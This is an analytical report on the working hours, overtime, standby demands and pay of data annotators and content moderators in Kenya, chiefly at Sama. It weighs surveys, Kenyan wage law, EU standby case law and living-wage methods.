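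In 2023 Sama promised contracts of at least one year to people who worked on long projects and had passed probation. If the client had no right to end or shrink the project early, the contract could instead run until the project ended. Sama could offer a shorter contract if it had good reason to think the project would end early or fall below the expected volume, but three senior managers, including the head of sales, had to approve the exception. Since clients can often leave early, the protection workers got from the promise depended largely on how readily those managers approved exceptions.

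Two years later, Fairwork found that Sama had not made one-year contracts the default but had provided evidence that its contracts now lasted as long as the projects. Fairwork considered this a significant improvement. Faith, an image annotator who had joined in 2023, said that Sama renewed her contract every six months with no guarantee of further renewal. Her projects may have been that short, or Sama may not have applied the new policy to her. David had been on a series of fixed-term contracts since 2021, and as of October 2025 Sama gave no permanent contracts even to people with several years of service. Fairwork's standard is that workers should have the option of a permanent contract after three years.

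Matching contracts to projects may still have helped some workers when Sama lost Meta as a client in 2026. Sama announced redundancies instead of waiting for all the contracts to expire, which suggests that many of the 1,108 people affected had time left on theirs. Those workers could claim notice pay, and severance if they had completed a year. If they had been on one-month contracts, Sama could have let most of them go within weeks and owed them almost nothing.

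## Measuring overtime and finding what is unpaid

Workers who worry about getting another contract rarely refuse overtime, but an investigator cannot easily tell from a complaint about long hours whether the employer owes them money. To find out, the investigator needs four numbers for each week: contracted hours, hours worked, hours paid and the legal limit on hours.

Suppose an annotator in Nairobi has a 45-hour contract, works 50 hours and gets the usual salary. The week is within Kenya's legal limit, but the annotator needs back pay for five unpaid hours. A colleague who works 60 daytime hours every week on full overtime pay has no unpaid hours, but is over the limit and needs a shorter week.

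### What the 2026 questionnaire shows

Pidoux and colleagues describe overwork as routine, mainly because 38 of 62 respondents (61%) said they worked more than eight hours a day. That percentage doesn't measure how many people worked overtime, because 27 of the 61 respondents who gave their contracted hours had contracts for more than eight hours a day and could be among the 38 without exceeding them.

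The firmer evidence comes from a smaller group of eleven Sama workers, who said that their contracts were for six to eight hours a day and that they worked more than eight. They make up 46% of the 24 Sama workers with such contracts. If those 24 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 65%. At Majorel, eight of the ten people who gave their contracted hours also had contracts for six to eight hours, and most workers there stayed within that range.

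The questionnaire may also have missed other people's overtime, since someone contracted for nine hours who worked twelve would have ticked "more than 8 hours" on both questions.

On the other hand, some of the 11 may not have worked overtime. Spread over five days, Sama's 45-hour week came to nine hours a day. A worker who thought of this as eight hours of work plus lunch could have given eight as the contracted hours and nine as the actual ones. Pidoux and colleagues describe two people with nine-hour days. M, a manager, had breaks totalling an hour, so he or she worked about eight hours. S, a moderator, had breaks of no more than five minutes and worked nearly nine. If Sama spread the 45 hours over six days, the contracted day was seven and a half hours, and anything above eight was real overtime. The published results don't cover breaks or days per week, so it's unclear how many of the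 11 worked overtime.

They also don't show how far past eight hours the 11 went, or whether Sama paid them for it. The questionnaire is reasonable evidence that many Sama workers had longer days than they thought they had agreed to, but not of how much overtime went unpaid.

### Kenya's limits and overtime rates

Pidoux and colleagues also say that national labour law sets an eight-hour standard in every country they surveyed, but this appears to be wrong for Kenya. Their source is a guide by Rivermate, a company that employs staff abroad on behalf of other firms. The guide describes a 40-hour week as common for professional jobs and typical of Rivermate's own contracts, but says that normal hours can go up to 52 a week.

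The Employment Act, as published by Kenya Law, gives every employee one rest day in seven but sets no maximum number of hours. *The Regulation of Wages (General) Order, 1982*, which covers employees outside agriculture, allows a normal week of up to 52 hours over six days, an average of eight hours and forty minutes a day. Its only daily limit is for children under 16. A nine-hour day may be too long for someone who watches violent videos, but it is legal for an adult, and the company could easily rebut a report that calls it illegal.

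With overtime, the maximum is 116 hours in any two weeks, or 58 a week on average. The limits for night workers are higher, at 60 normal hours a week and 144 in two weeks with overtime. This is hard to defend, since night work is usually more tiring. WageIndicator also notes that Kenyan law provides no extra pay for it. Many data workers work American hours and so may fall under the higher limits. The Order does not define night work, so it is unclear which limits apply to someone who alternates between day and night shifts.

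Overtime pay is one and a half times the normal hourly rate, or double on rest days and public holidays. The Order applies the higher rate to time beyond "the normal number of hours per week". This seems to mean the hours in the worker's contract, because the Order caps the normal week at 52 hours and lets employers set a shorter one. Chambers' *Employment 2022* (2022), a guide for lawyers, also counts overtime from the contractual hours. An employer could instead read the phrase as 52 hours for everyone, so that a worker with a 45-hour contract would earn no overtime premium for the first seven extra hours. Even if a court accepted that reading, the worker could still claim ordinary pay for those hours, since the Employment Act requires employers to pay all wages earned for work under the contract.

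A vague contract helps the employer under either reading. If overtime starts only after the 48th hour of Teleperformance's 45-to-48-hour week, managers can ask workers for up to 13 additional hours a month without paying them more.

In Kenya, the banknote printer De La Rue dismissed Daniel Njuguna for refusing to work extra hours without pay. Judge Linnet Ndolo found the dismissal unlawful because the instruction to work unpaid was unlawful, according to the Kenyan news site Pulse.

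Proving the hours is harder. In a case on Kenya Law (2024), a trial court dismissed a claim for four hours of overtime a day because the worker had no evidence, and the worker appealed. In another case on Kenya Law (2025), a judge awarded a group of workers 942,000 shillings after finding that their employer had paid overtime for only one month out of more than a year. The employer appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly shifted the burden of proof onto it. Either decision may have changed on appeal, so the outcome needs checking before anyone relies on it. Both disputes are good reasons to keep a record of hours from the first week.

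### Where unpaid time comes from

Managers don't have to order anyone to stay late if the day's target doesn't fit into the shift. To test a target, an investigator can add up everything the worker has to do:

time needed = (tasks × minutes per task) + corrections + meetings + delays

The time needed for a day's tasks and other required work should be no more than the length of the shift minus breaks. M, the manager in Pidoux and colleagues' study, had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day. Suppose each worker had to complete 50 tasks, at nine minutes each, in eight working hours. The tasks would take 450 of the 480 minutes. A 20-minute meeting and 30 minutes of corrections would bring the total to 500 minutes, so the worker would work 20 extra minutes a day, or an hour and 40 minutes over a five-day week. If the software also failed for half an hour one day, the worker would finish 50 minutes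 late that day.

The minutes per task need to include loading the item, checking the guideline and recording the decision. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) describes a Colombian moderator, Álvaro, whose target was 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each one. Viewing alone would take three hours and 45 minutes. His shift ran from six in the morning to three in the afternoon with two hours of breaks, which left seven hours, or 28 seconds per video. The target may well have fitted the shift, depending on how long he needed after each video. A large number of tasks is therefore weak evidence of overtime unless someone has timed the work.

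Meetings can lead to unpaid overtime even when they take place during a paid shift. If a worker attends a half-hour meeting at ten in the morning and the day's target stays the same, the worker has to make up the half hour in the evening. The employer can truthfully say that it pays for meetings, but the evening work is unpaid. Wellness sessions, training and system failures can have the same effect, so a moderator may have to stay late to make up for a counselling session.

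Corrections can have the same effect, especially when they don't count towards the next day's target, as with the Indian annotators. Firms have a fair reason not to reward careless work, but if a client changes its guideline after the annotator has followed it, the annotator works for free because of someone else's decision. Pressure to work faster also tends to produce more mistakes. Lawrence, a worker who spoke to AlgorithmWatch, said his employer raised both its hourly task target and the accuracy it required.

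Understaffing can cause overtime. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, moderators said that when a shortage of staff left them with more items to review, they had to stay until they had finished them all. This sometimes kept them at work until after public transport had stopped, which made the journey home unsafe. Paying for those hours would have solved only part of the problem, because the workers also needed more colleagues or a safe way home.

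An employer's claim that the extra hours were voluntary is less plausible the more a worker loses by going home on time. Álvaro and his colleagues could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary if they missed their targets. Altiorem's summary of Equidem's research mentions a worker in Ghana whose bonus was 72% of his income, so he could hardly treat the target as optional. Some Sama workers told Fairwork that they felt pressured to do unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal.

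Equidem's interviews suggest that the problem goes beyond one company. One of its investigators, writing for IHRB, reports that workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines were routinely forced to do unpaid overtime and training, though the interviews can't show what share of workers this affects. Altiorem's summary mentions that Remotasks workers in Kenya were forced to work unpaid overtime to meet client targets they were not told about. Remotasks was a Scale AI platform, so its workers may have had no contracted hours to exceed. For workers paid per task, it is more useful to measure the time spent on training, rejected tasks and waiting, and add it to the time spent on paid tasks.

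In response to Equidem's report, OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, while Meta pointed to the support it requires its suppliers to give moderators (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Without attendance and pay records, neither reply helps much in establishing the hours worked. OpenAI could have published how many workers it spoke to and which records it checked.

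### What unpaid hours do to hourly pay

Sama's minimum salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month. If that was for a 45-hour week, a worker averaged 45 hours × 52 weeks ÷ 12 months = 195 hours a month and earned about 158 shillings an hour.

If a worker does five unpaid hours a week, the same salary covers about 217 hours, and hourly pay falls to about 142 shillings. This is in effect a 10% pay cut, though it does not show on the payslip.

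The employer owes more if the extra hours count as overtime. At one and a half times 158 shillings an hour, five hours a week come to about 5,130 shillings a month, or two months' salary over a year.

An employer might calculate a lower figure by dividing the monthly salary by 225, as the Order does with the monthly minimum wage to set a minimum hourly rate. The divisor is roughly the number of hours in a month of 52-hour weeks. For Sama's salary, this gives 137 shillings an hour and about 4,450 shillings a month in overtime. Dividing by 195 is fairer to someone with a 45-hour contract, but a claim should show both calculations so that a dispute about the formula doesn't distract from the missing pay.

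Unpaid overtime matters most to people on low salaries. Fairwork's statement *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) says that data workers barely earn more than the minimum wage, especially once unpaid overtime and corrections are included.

### Sama's overtime policy and automated targets

In 2023 Sama introduced measures to eliminate unpaid overtime, which helped it earn both of Fairwork's points for pay. Two years later, workers told Fairwork that they could still go unpaid for time spent reaching targets, correcting tasks, and attending meetings and wellness sessions. Sama then revised its Overtime Policy and told workers and managers about the change. Fairwork accepted this as enough to earn the point for paying at least the minimum wage for all hours worked.

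That was generous, given what happened after the first promise. The revised policy was a commitment workers could cite in a dispute, but a policy document is weak evidence of what a company pays. Fairwork also found too little evidence that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 commitments from 2023.

It is also unclear whether the policy covers corrections. In explaining the score, Fairwork says that Sama updated the policy to count "these activities" as payable, which seems to include targets and corrections. But the examples of paid working time in Fairwork's list of changes are meetings, wellness sessions and delays that the worker could not prevent. A manager could argue that the worker could have prevented a mistake, so the time spent fixing it is unpaid. Workers should ask for the policy itself and check whether it mentions rejected work.

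The revised policy also allows time off in place of overtime pay. Some workers may prefer this, particularly after several late nights. But WageIndicator notes that Kenyan law does not provide for it, and Judge Ndolo objected specifically to overtime without monetary compensation. An hour off for each hour of overtime is also worth less than pay at one and a half times the normal rate. The option would be fair only if it gave workers 90 minutes off for each hour of overtime and let them choose between time off and pay.

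Sama's other change was to have software set daily targets from the team's average performance, so that they would fit standard working hours. This makes sense in principle, because meetings will still cause unpaid work unless targets fall to make room for them. But the result depends on which images and hours the software counts. Suppose each team member finishes 45 images during the shift and another five in an unpaid hour afterwards. If the software counts all 50 images but only the rostered hours, it will set a target of 50, and the team will have to keep working the unpaid hour to meet it.

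An average also makes a poor minimum requirement. In most teams, many people are slower than average, and they would have to stay late or risk a warning. If they stay late and produce more, the average rises again. A safer target would be one that nearly everyone on the team can reach within paid hours at the required accuracy, with time left for meetings and corrections.

If workers had been doing unpaid overtime and the two changes worked, Sama should afterwards have paid for more overtime or people should have gone home earlier. If total overtime pay and finishing times both stayed the same, with similar staff numbers and workloads, the new policy probably made little difference. It would also help to know how many people reached their target by the end of the shift, before and after the software took over. Fairwork did not report these figures, and because Sama began winding down in late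 2026, they would now have to come from its old records.

### Comparing the records

No single record shows unpaid overtime, because a roster contains only the planned hours and a payslip only the pay. The following week is an invented example for an annotator with a 45-hour contract and a one-hour unpaid break each day.

| Day | Roster | First login to last logout | Ride home | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
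| Monday | 8:00–18:00 | 7:55–18:00 | 18:15 | 9 h 05 min |
| Tuesday | 8:00–18:00 | 7:50–19:20 | 19:35 | 10 h 30 min |
| Wednesday | 8:00–18:00 | 8:00–18:10 | 18:20 | 9 h 10 min |
| Thursday | 8:00–18:00 | 7:55–20:10 | 20:30 | 11 h 15 min |
| Friday | 8:00–18:00 | 8:00–19:00 | 19:10 | 10 h |

The total is 50 hours, five more than in the contract. If the payslip shows only the normal salary, the annotator has a good case for five hours of overtime pay.

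The company may reply that the annotator stayed logged in while chatting or waiting for a bus. Task completion times can test this. If the annotator submitted images until 20:05 on Thursday, the login record is probably right. Messages from a supervisor asking people to stay would be even better evidence, because they would also show that the company knew about the extra work.

Login records can also understate hours. They may miss a meeting held away from the computer, and some software counts only active time and leaves out time lost to system failures. Records from a client's system may use another time zone, so that a logout at 18:00 in Nairobi appears as 15:00 in Universal Time. An investigator should check one entry against a known event before relying on the rest.

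Records of the ride home are an independent check on when work ended. If the employer runs a staff bus, its log should show when people left. Otherwise, a taxi receipt or a mobile money payment to a minibus driver can show the approximate time. These records give the latest time work could have ended, so they are most useful for confirming a late finish that already appears in the login record.

Employers may pay overtime a month late, so it is worth checking the following month's payslip too. The Employment Act requires payslips to show gross pay and deductions, but not hours. It doesn't require payslips for people engaged for six months or less, which would include many of the data workers with the least secure jobs. These workers can compare the money they received with the salary in the contract, after tax and other deductions. A payment labelled as a bonus might be overtime pay, in which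 case the company should be able to show how it calculated the amount.

Records from several people can help explain why the overtime happened. If a whole team logged out at about 19:30 on the same evening, the likely reason is a deadline, a staff shortage or a system failure. If the same three people stay late every day while the rest leave on time, the target may be too high for slower workers, or those three may need more training. Either way, the company owes the workers for the extra time if it required them to finish the work.

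Workers should collect this evidence early. The Employment Act gives them three years to complain to a labour officer about wages unlawfully withheld, and the officer can inspect the employer's records for the previous 36 months. But the records the Act requires include weekly rest days, not daily start and finish times. Teleperformance said it deletes records such as building and system access logs once a worker has been deactivated from its system for more than 12 or 20 months. Someone who complains two years after leaving may therefore be within the time limit but unable to get the logs. A photo of each week's roster and a daily note of start and finish times take a minute to make, and a worker can keep both without copying any client material.

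## Measuring demands on availability: shifts, standby and waiting for work

A daily note of start and finish times leaves out the evening a worker spent waiting for a supervisor's call, and the Sunday plans the worker cancelled because the roster changed. Such demands can disrupt someone's life without adding an hour to the working week. They are also harder to investigate than overtime, partly because people use "round-the-clock availability" for four different things:

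- an operation that runs day and night, with people working set shifts
- shifts that the employer changes at short notice
- being on call, which means staying reachable outside shifts and starting work if the employer asks
- waiting, often unpaid, for tasks to arrive

### Round-the-clock shifts

The Teleperformance contracts that mention a "24/7 environment" are good evidence that the office never closes and that a moderator may have to work nights. They are not evidence that the company can call the moderator in on a day off, because an office can stay open all night with only some of its staff on shift, as a hospital does.

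*Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) describes the shifts at Sama, where Gebrekidan started moderating Facebook posts in 2021. Gebrekidan later collected accounts from more than 15 people, mainly former colleagues. Sama based its shifts on the client's demand for continuous cover. It had four, each nine hours long including an hour's break: 7:00 to 16:00, 10:00 to 19:00, 19:00 to 4:00 and 22:00 to 7:00. Together they covered the whole day, and nobody had to work more than one.

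Continuous cover is more likely to reduce workers' free time when a team is small. According to Gebrekidan, Sama had about 20 moderators for one African language. If each worked five shifts a week, they could staff the 28 weekly shifts with between three and four people on average, before any leave or sickness. For Tigrinya, a language spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea, Sama hired only eight people in March 2021, during the war in Tigray. On the same assumptions, they could provide an average of 1.4 people per shift. Gebrekidan doesn't describe how Sama divided the eight among the shifts, but a colleague could easily have lost a day off when one of them was ill.

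### Changed shifts and late finishes

The evidence that firms change shifts at short notice comes mostly from a few individuals. S, a moderator in the study by Pidoux and colleagues, reported arbitrary schedule changes, but the study doesn't record how many there were or how much warning S had.

Vivian, the moderator who never heard from her firm again after going on the bench, told AlgorithmWatch that even a minor drop in productivity or a disagreement with the automated quality check could affect her shifts. If so, a worker can't tell whether she was given night shifts because the client needed them or because she had a bad score. An investigator could compare scores with rosters within a language team. If people with low scores repeatedly get the least popular shifts, the firm is probably using the roster to punish them.

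A same-day change of workplace can be as disruptive as a change of shift. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* describes moderators who arrived at one office, having already planned their journey home from it, and learned that they had to work at another.

Some of the workers also had to stay late until they had cleared the queue. Someone who doesn't know whether a shift will end at seven or at ten can't promise to collect a child from a neighbour. The study doesn't report how many shifts ran late or at which company, so it establishes a serious problem but not how common it was.

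At Sama, a worker who arrived late, for example because of a delayed bus, could lose part of a day off. Ava Theodore, whose name Gebrekidan changed, had to log in at 7:00 and record exactly eight hours of reviewing in Meta's software. She had to make up any missed minutes during her break, after work or at the weekend. The total can still come to eight hours a day, so this isn't necessarily unpaid overtime.

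Ava got up at five to travel to work by *matatu*, a public minibus. Sama had provided a van but withdrew it in 2022. Gebrekidan calls this retaliation against workers who had spoken publicly about their conditions, while Ava said she wasn't sure. Her shift ended eleven hours after she got up, and she still had to travel home.

### Tracing the "24 hour availability" complaint

Being on call may be the most intrusive of the four demands, but it has the least evidence. Much of that evidence is a quotation from one worker: "They take the '24 hour availability' thing way too seriously." *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, a University of Edinburgh student report by Ankers-Brailsford, repeats the quotation and cites page 32 of Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer*, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

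Ankers-Brailsford doesn't name the speaker's country or employer. Equidem interviewed people in four countries, so we can't assume the complaint concerns Kenya, let alone Sama. The worker's meaning is also unclear, since the complaint could be about a manager who phones at midnight or one who keeps moving shifts. Anyone planning to use the quotation should check the passage in Equidem's report and, if it's still unclear, ask Equidem for the context without asking for the worker's name.

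This check is worthwhile because some of Ankers-Brailsford's references are wrong. For example, the footnote for a moderator's death in March 2025 cites a Fairwork report from 2023, which is too early to be the source. This is probably a numbering mistake.

Ankers-Brailsford also writes that working 18 to 20 hours a day is "not uncommon", citing the commentary for IHRB by one of Equidem's investigators. The commentary describes such schedules as frequent but gives no number of workers who had them. Since nobody can work 20 hours a day for long, the figure may describe a few unusually long days, or it may include time when people had to be available but weren't working.

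Calls at home may have been less common among Kenyan moderators than the quotation suggests. Just over half of those who told Pidoux and colleagues where they worked said they worked only on site. Sama's moderators reviewed posts in Meta's own system and could not take their phones onto the production floor. A supervisor who needed help at night would probably have had to ask someone to come in. The 27 people who split their time between home and the office would know better whether managers expected them to log in after hours.

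Pidoux and colleagues conclude that outsourcing firms consistently demand extensive availability. They infer this from the 61% of respondents who worked more than eight hours a day, and report no direct measure of how much notice workers got, calls outside shifts or time spent waiting for work. Their conclusion may be right, but the survey doesn't establish it, because long days can be predictable.

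They also suggest that employers should recognise availability as a professional skill, because it shows commitment and an ability to adapt. This is well meant, but an employer that treats availability as a skill could mark down a single parent for lacking it. It would be better to limit how much availability employers can demand and to pay workers for it.

### Waiting for tasks

The best figures on waiting come from a US survey of 160 data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. In it, 85% said their employer expected them to be on call when no tasks were available. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks.

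Unpaid waiting can greatly reduce hourly earnings. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Adding three unpaid hours of waiting lowers the hourly rate to $13.59, and adding eight lowers it to $11.76. Of the 22 respondents who had calculated their hourly pay with waiting included, 73% believed they had earned less than the minimum wage at some point. People who suspect they are underpaid are more likely to do this calculation, so the 73% can't be applied to the other 138 respondents.

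These figures also combine people with different rights. Under American labour law, an employee who has to stay logged in is "engaged to wait", and the employer generally has to pay for that time. An employee who is free to leave and do other things is "waiting to be engaged" and generally has no right to pay for it. These rules don't cover independent contractors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't separate the waiting times of employees and contractors, so it is unclear how much of the unpaid waiting was illegal.

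Platform workers can wait much longer. According to the Pulitzer Center (2025), an American organisation that supports journalism, the platform Mindrift advertised more than 5,770 freelance jobs between March and July 2025. Many workers there said they had gone weeks or even months without a task after joining. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers would leave their computers on and start at three in the morning when well-paid tasks appeared. Although nobody had ordered them to do this, the fear of missing out had much the same effect.

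For annotators on a monthly salary at an outsourcing firm, the greater risk is being benched, or kept on call until there is work. AlgorithmWatch reports that staying on call in effect prevents benched workers in Kenya from taking another job, and that non-compete clauses are also common. How much being on call restricts a worker depends mainly on the terms of recall. Workers who get two weeks' notice can take casual work in the meantime, which they couldn't safely commit to if they had to come in the next day or lose their place.

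### Questions that would measure availability

A questionnaire should ask about a recent period that people can remember, such as the past four weeks:

1. How many days before each week began did you receive your roster?
2. How many times did your employer then change your shift or workplace, and how much notice did you get each time?
3. On how many days did you have to stay late, and when did you find out?
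4. How many times did your employer contact you outside your shifts, and how often did you then have to work?
5. How quickly did you have to reply or start?
6. What happened the last time you refused, or what did you expect would happen?
7. How many hours did you spend waiting for tasks, where were you, and did you receive pay for them?
8. If you were on the bench, how soon would you have had to return, and could you have taken another job?

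The most important question is whether workers can turn down an extra shift without consequences. Many will be glad of the offer if they can, but it is closer to an order when refusing lowers their score or puts their next contract at risk.

The second question leaves out swaps that workers arrange among themselves, which are usually a sign of a good roster. Researchers should report the shortest notice as well as the typical notice. A worker who gets two weeks' notice of 19 shifts and two hours' notice of one has a long average notice, but may remember only the late one because it made them miss a funeral.

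The answers are fairly easy to check because roster photos and group chat messages have dates, and a phone's call history shows when a supervisor rang. It is best not to add the results into a single score, because an hour on call at home is less of a burden than an hour watching violent videos. If a worker has 45 hours of shifts, ten hours on call and three hours of unpaid waiting, each figure may support a different claim.

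### When standby counts as working time

European Union law counts all time as either working time or rest. The leading case on standby away from the workplace is *D.J. v Radiotelevizija Slovenija*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in March 2021. D.J. was a technician at transmission stations in the Slovenian mountains. He worked 12 regular hours a day and was on standby for another six. He could leave the site during standby, but he had to answer his phone and be able to return within an hour. The broadcaster paid him 20% of his basic salary for standby, and he sued to have those hours treated as overtime.

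The court held that a whole standby period counts as working time if the employer's demands very significantly limit how the worker can use it. Judges should look mainly at how quickly the worker has to respond and how often calls come. If the worker has only a few minutes to respond, the whole period will normally count as working time. D.J. lived in accommodation at the remote site, where he had few ways to spend his free time, but this did not help his claim because the location imposed those limits, not his employer. The court left the final decision to the Slovenian judges, though his claim looked fairly weak because he had an hour to respond. In 2018 the same court had ruled in favour of a Belgian firefighter who had to reach his station within eight minutes.

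A moderator in Barcelona who had to log in within five minutes of a message would therefore have a strong case that the whole evening was working time, while a colleague who only had to confirm next week's roster by morning would not. A moderator who has to sit in the office with an empty queue is working, since the employer requires them to be there. These rules protect workers' rest and limit their hours, but national law and contracts set the rate of pay for standby.

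None of this directly helps an annotator in Nairobi. EU data protection law can apply to records outside Europe, but a head office in Paris doesn't bring a Kenyan job under EU rules on working time. Kenya's Employment Act and general wages order don't appear to say when standby counts as work. A claim for standby time would depend largely on the contract and on how much control the employer had over the worker's time. Workers should be able to claim for the time they spend handling a call, but would find it harder to claim for the hours between calls.

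The Employment Act's right to one rest day in seven may offer a better argument. Someone who must stay reachable every day could argue that they never had a rest day. A Kenyan judge might find the European reasoning persuasive but would be free to ignore it.

A right to disconnect lets workers ignore work messages outside their working hours. France has required larger companies to negotiate over this right since 2017, and Portugal generally forbids employers to contact staff during rest periods. No EU-wide law yet provides such a right. In Kenya, the Employment (Amendment) Bill 2022 proposed limits on contact outside working hours and compensation for employees who had to respond. It does not appear to have become law, so Kenyan data workers depend on their contracts for any such protection.

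### The case for shifts, and how to make them fair

There are good reasons to moderate social media at night. People post threats and live videos at all hours, and a call for violence can do harm before the office opens. Gebrekidan describes how hate speech surged on Facebook during the war in Tigray. The case for night work is much weaker for annotation. Someone has to correct a bill from a cashierless shop while the customer is still around, but a stored picture of a road sign can wait until morning. A firm may still want a night shift so that two people can share one desk and computer, but this saves the firm money, and workers should get part of the saving.

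Some people also prefer nights, though the reason may be conditions on the day shift rather than a liking for the hours. Lethabo Lubanzi, another of Gebrekidan's pseudonymous interviewees, permanently chose the night shift at Sama, working until four in the morning, to escape bullying and rivalry during the day. He found the night shift quiet and peaceful, but said it left him short of sleep and without a social life.

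Under a fair roster, workers would know their shifts at least two weeks ahead and could refuse later changes without a penalty. Firms should pay extra for nights and for changes at short notice, and provide transport when buses aren't running. They also need enough staff to cover illness without calling people in on their days off.

Workers also need time to sleep between shifts. EU law generally requires 11 hours of rest in every 24. On Sama's timetable, someone who finished at 4:00 and started the next shift at 10:00 would have had six hours to travel home, sleep and travel back. Gebrekidan doesn't report that Sama scheduled anyone this way, but a firm's software should prevent it.

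Kenya's Health Act of 2017 gives nursing mothers up to an hour of extra breaks in an eight-hour working period. These breaks are of limited use to a woman whose shift starts at ten at night while her baby is at home, so new mothers should be able to choose a day shift when they return from leave.

Cost does not justify refusing to pay for standby. At Sama's minimum salary of about 158 shillings an hour, a 20% allowance like the one D.J. received would give a worker who is on call for ten hours a week 316 shillings, or less than $2.50. A client that wants people ready at short notice can afford to pay that much more.

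## Judging pay against legal minimums and living costs

A worker can receive pay for every hour and still not earn enough to live on. Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings, or about $238, from August 2025. It can look generous, barely legal or far too low, depending on what an investigator compares it with. Six comparisons are worth making, in this order:

1. Monthly pay, with salary, allowances and bonuses listed separately, shows what the worker has to live on.
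2. Pay per hour worked can reverse a ranking, because a higher salary may come with a much longer week.
3. The legal minimum shows whether the employer is breaking the law, though a legal salary may not feed a family.
4. A living wage shows whether the pay covers a basic but decent life.
5. The local average shows how the worker is doing relative to other earners.
6. Pay for similar jobs shows whether the worker could do better elsewhere. A salary below a living wage may still be the best one on offer.

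Investigators usually side with the employer if they compare pay only with the legal minimum, and with the union if they compare it only with the average.

### What workers earned

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* reports contract salaries of 30,000 and 36,000 shillings a month at Teleperformance, and 40,000 plus a 20,000 allowance at Sama. These jobs had ended by 2023. The study doesn't explain the allowance. Both moderators who received it needed Kenyan work permits, so it may have been for relocating, and Kenyan colleagues may have received less.

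The bonuses of up to 20% are harder to count as pay because they were tied to targets that weren't in the contracts. A recruiter could describe the 36,000-shilling job as paying up to 43,200 even if the worker never got more than 36,000. Counting only bonuses that appear on payslips is safer.

Of the 58 people who answered the salary question in Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire, 5 earned less than $100 a month, 8 earned $100 to $250, 34 earned $251 to $500, 9 earned $501 to $1,000 and 2 preferred not to say. So 47 of the 56 who gave a figure (84%) earned $500 or less. The paper gives this number as 42, which leaves out the five who earned under $100. All nine people who earned more than $500 had worked at Sama, but so had some of the lowest earners.

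The $251 to $500 band is too wide to show much about workers' living standards. At the 2025 exchange rate, it runs from about 32,000 to 65,000 shillings, which could mean real hardship or a fairly comfortable life. Exchange rates can also move people between bands. A salary of 30,805 shillings was worth about $256 in mid-2022 but $238 in August 2025, so two people on the same pay might have chosen different bands.

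In Wilson and colleagues' more recent Kenyan survey, from December 2025, the most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, which 42 of the 134 respondents reported, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earns $250 a month for 50 hours a week makes about $1.15 an hour. People with longer hours or more experience tended to earn more, but those who saw graphic material more often did not, so employers don't seem to pay extra for the most unpleasant part of the job.

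### Which legal minimum applies

Kenya raised its general minimum wage by 12% from 1 May 2026. The *Kenya Gazette*'s *The Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026* (2026) sets a different minimum for each occupation and area. In Nairobi, a labourer on a monthly contract must get at least 18,047 shillings, a junior clerk 23,350, and a general clerk, receptionist or telephone operator 27,797. The order doesn't list annotators or moderators. Applying written guidelines at a computer is closer to a clerk's work than a labourer's, though an employer would prefer the labourer's rate.

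These rates exclude housing, for which Kenyan employers usually add 15%. That brings the minimum to about 20,755 shillings for a labourer, 26,850 for a junior clerk and 31,970 for a general clerk. If Sama's 30,805 shillings included housing, its pay was well above the minimums for a labourer and a junior clerk but 4% below that for a general clerk. If Sama paid for housing on top, its pay was above all three.

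Whether a salary meets the legal minimum also depends on the date. When Sama set this salary in 2025, the labourer's rate was 16,114 shillings, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026). Kenya's Ministry of Labour set that rate in *The Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2024*. If the general clerk's rate also rose by 12% in 2026, the 2025 minimum with housing was about 28,500 shillings, and Sama's salary was above it on any reading. An unchanged salary could therefore have become illegal in May 2026. It would likewise be unfair to judge a 2022 Teleperformance contract by the 2026 rates.

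The hourly rates in the order are easy to misuse. The minimum for a Nairobi labourer is 161 shillings an hour, slightly more than the 158 that Sama's salary works out to. This doesn't show that Sama broke the law, because the hourly rates appear to be for people hired by the hour. Their minimum is about twice that of labourers on monthly contracts, which comes to 80 shillings an hour when the monthly wage is divided by the 225 hours that the wage rules use. The order also contains misprints, such as an hourly rate of 1,754.68 shillings for cooks and waiters in Nairobi, which is more than their daily rate.

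The government published a second notice on 26 June with the same rate for Nairobi labourers (Amadala and Lawi, 2026, *Wage order sparks hope, pressure as Kenya balances workers' pay*). Employers have to backdate the increase to 1 May. Kenya's main union federation objected to the notice and demanded the 12% rise exactly as the president had announced it (The Standard, 2026, *Cotu rejects new wages published by Labour CS*). The Nairobi labourer's rate rose by exactly 12%, so any shortfall would have to be in other rates.

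Some legal minimums are so low that almost any employer would meet them, which makes them useless as a test of pay. Fairwork confirmed that Sama paid more than the statutory minimum in Uganda. Sama's lowest salary in Kampala was 918,482 Ugandan shillings a month (about $266), but the minimum, which dates from 1984, is 6,000 shillings a month (less than $2).

### The dispute over Sama's living wage

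Sama said it set salaries with the Anker method, a widely used way of estimating living wages developed by Richard and Martha Anker. The method starts with the price of a nutritious low-cost diet for a family of typical size in the area. It adds the cost of decent housing, health care, schooling through secondary level and other essentials, plus a small margin, as *Living Wage Report and 2024 Update for Rural Kericho, Kenya* (2024) explains. It then divides the total by the number of full-time workers in a typical family, usually between one and two, and adds taxes and compulsory payroll deductions.

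In rural Kericho, a tea-growing area, a family needed 44,068 shillings a month in June 2022, and the living wage for one worker was 26,932, according to the Global Living Wage Coalition (2023). The wage is 61% of the family's costs because the method assumes a second adult also earns something.

Fairwork found that Sama's calculation left dependants out of food costs. To see how much this can matter, suppose a family of two adults and three children spends 20,000 shillings a month on food (4,000 each), 10,000 on housing and 14,000 on everything else, a total of 44,000. One adult works full time and the other 60% of full time, so the living wage before tax is 44,000 ÷ 1.6 = 27,500 shillings. Leaving out the children's food lowers the total to 32,000 and the living wage to 20,000, a drop of 27%.

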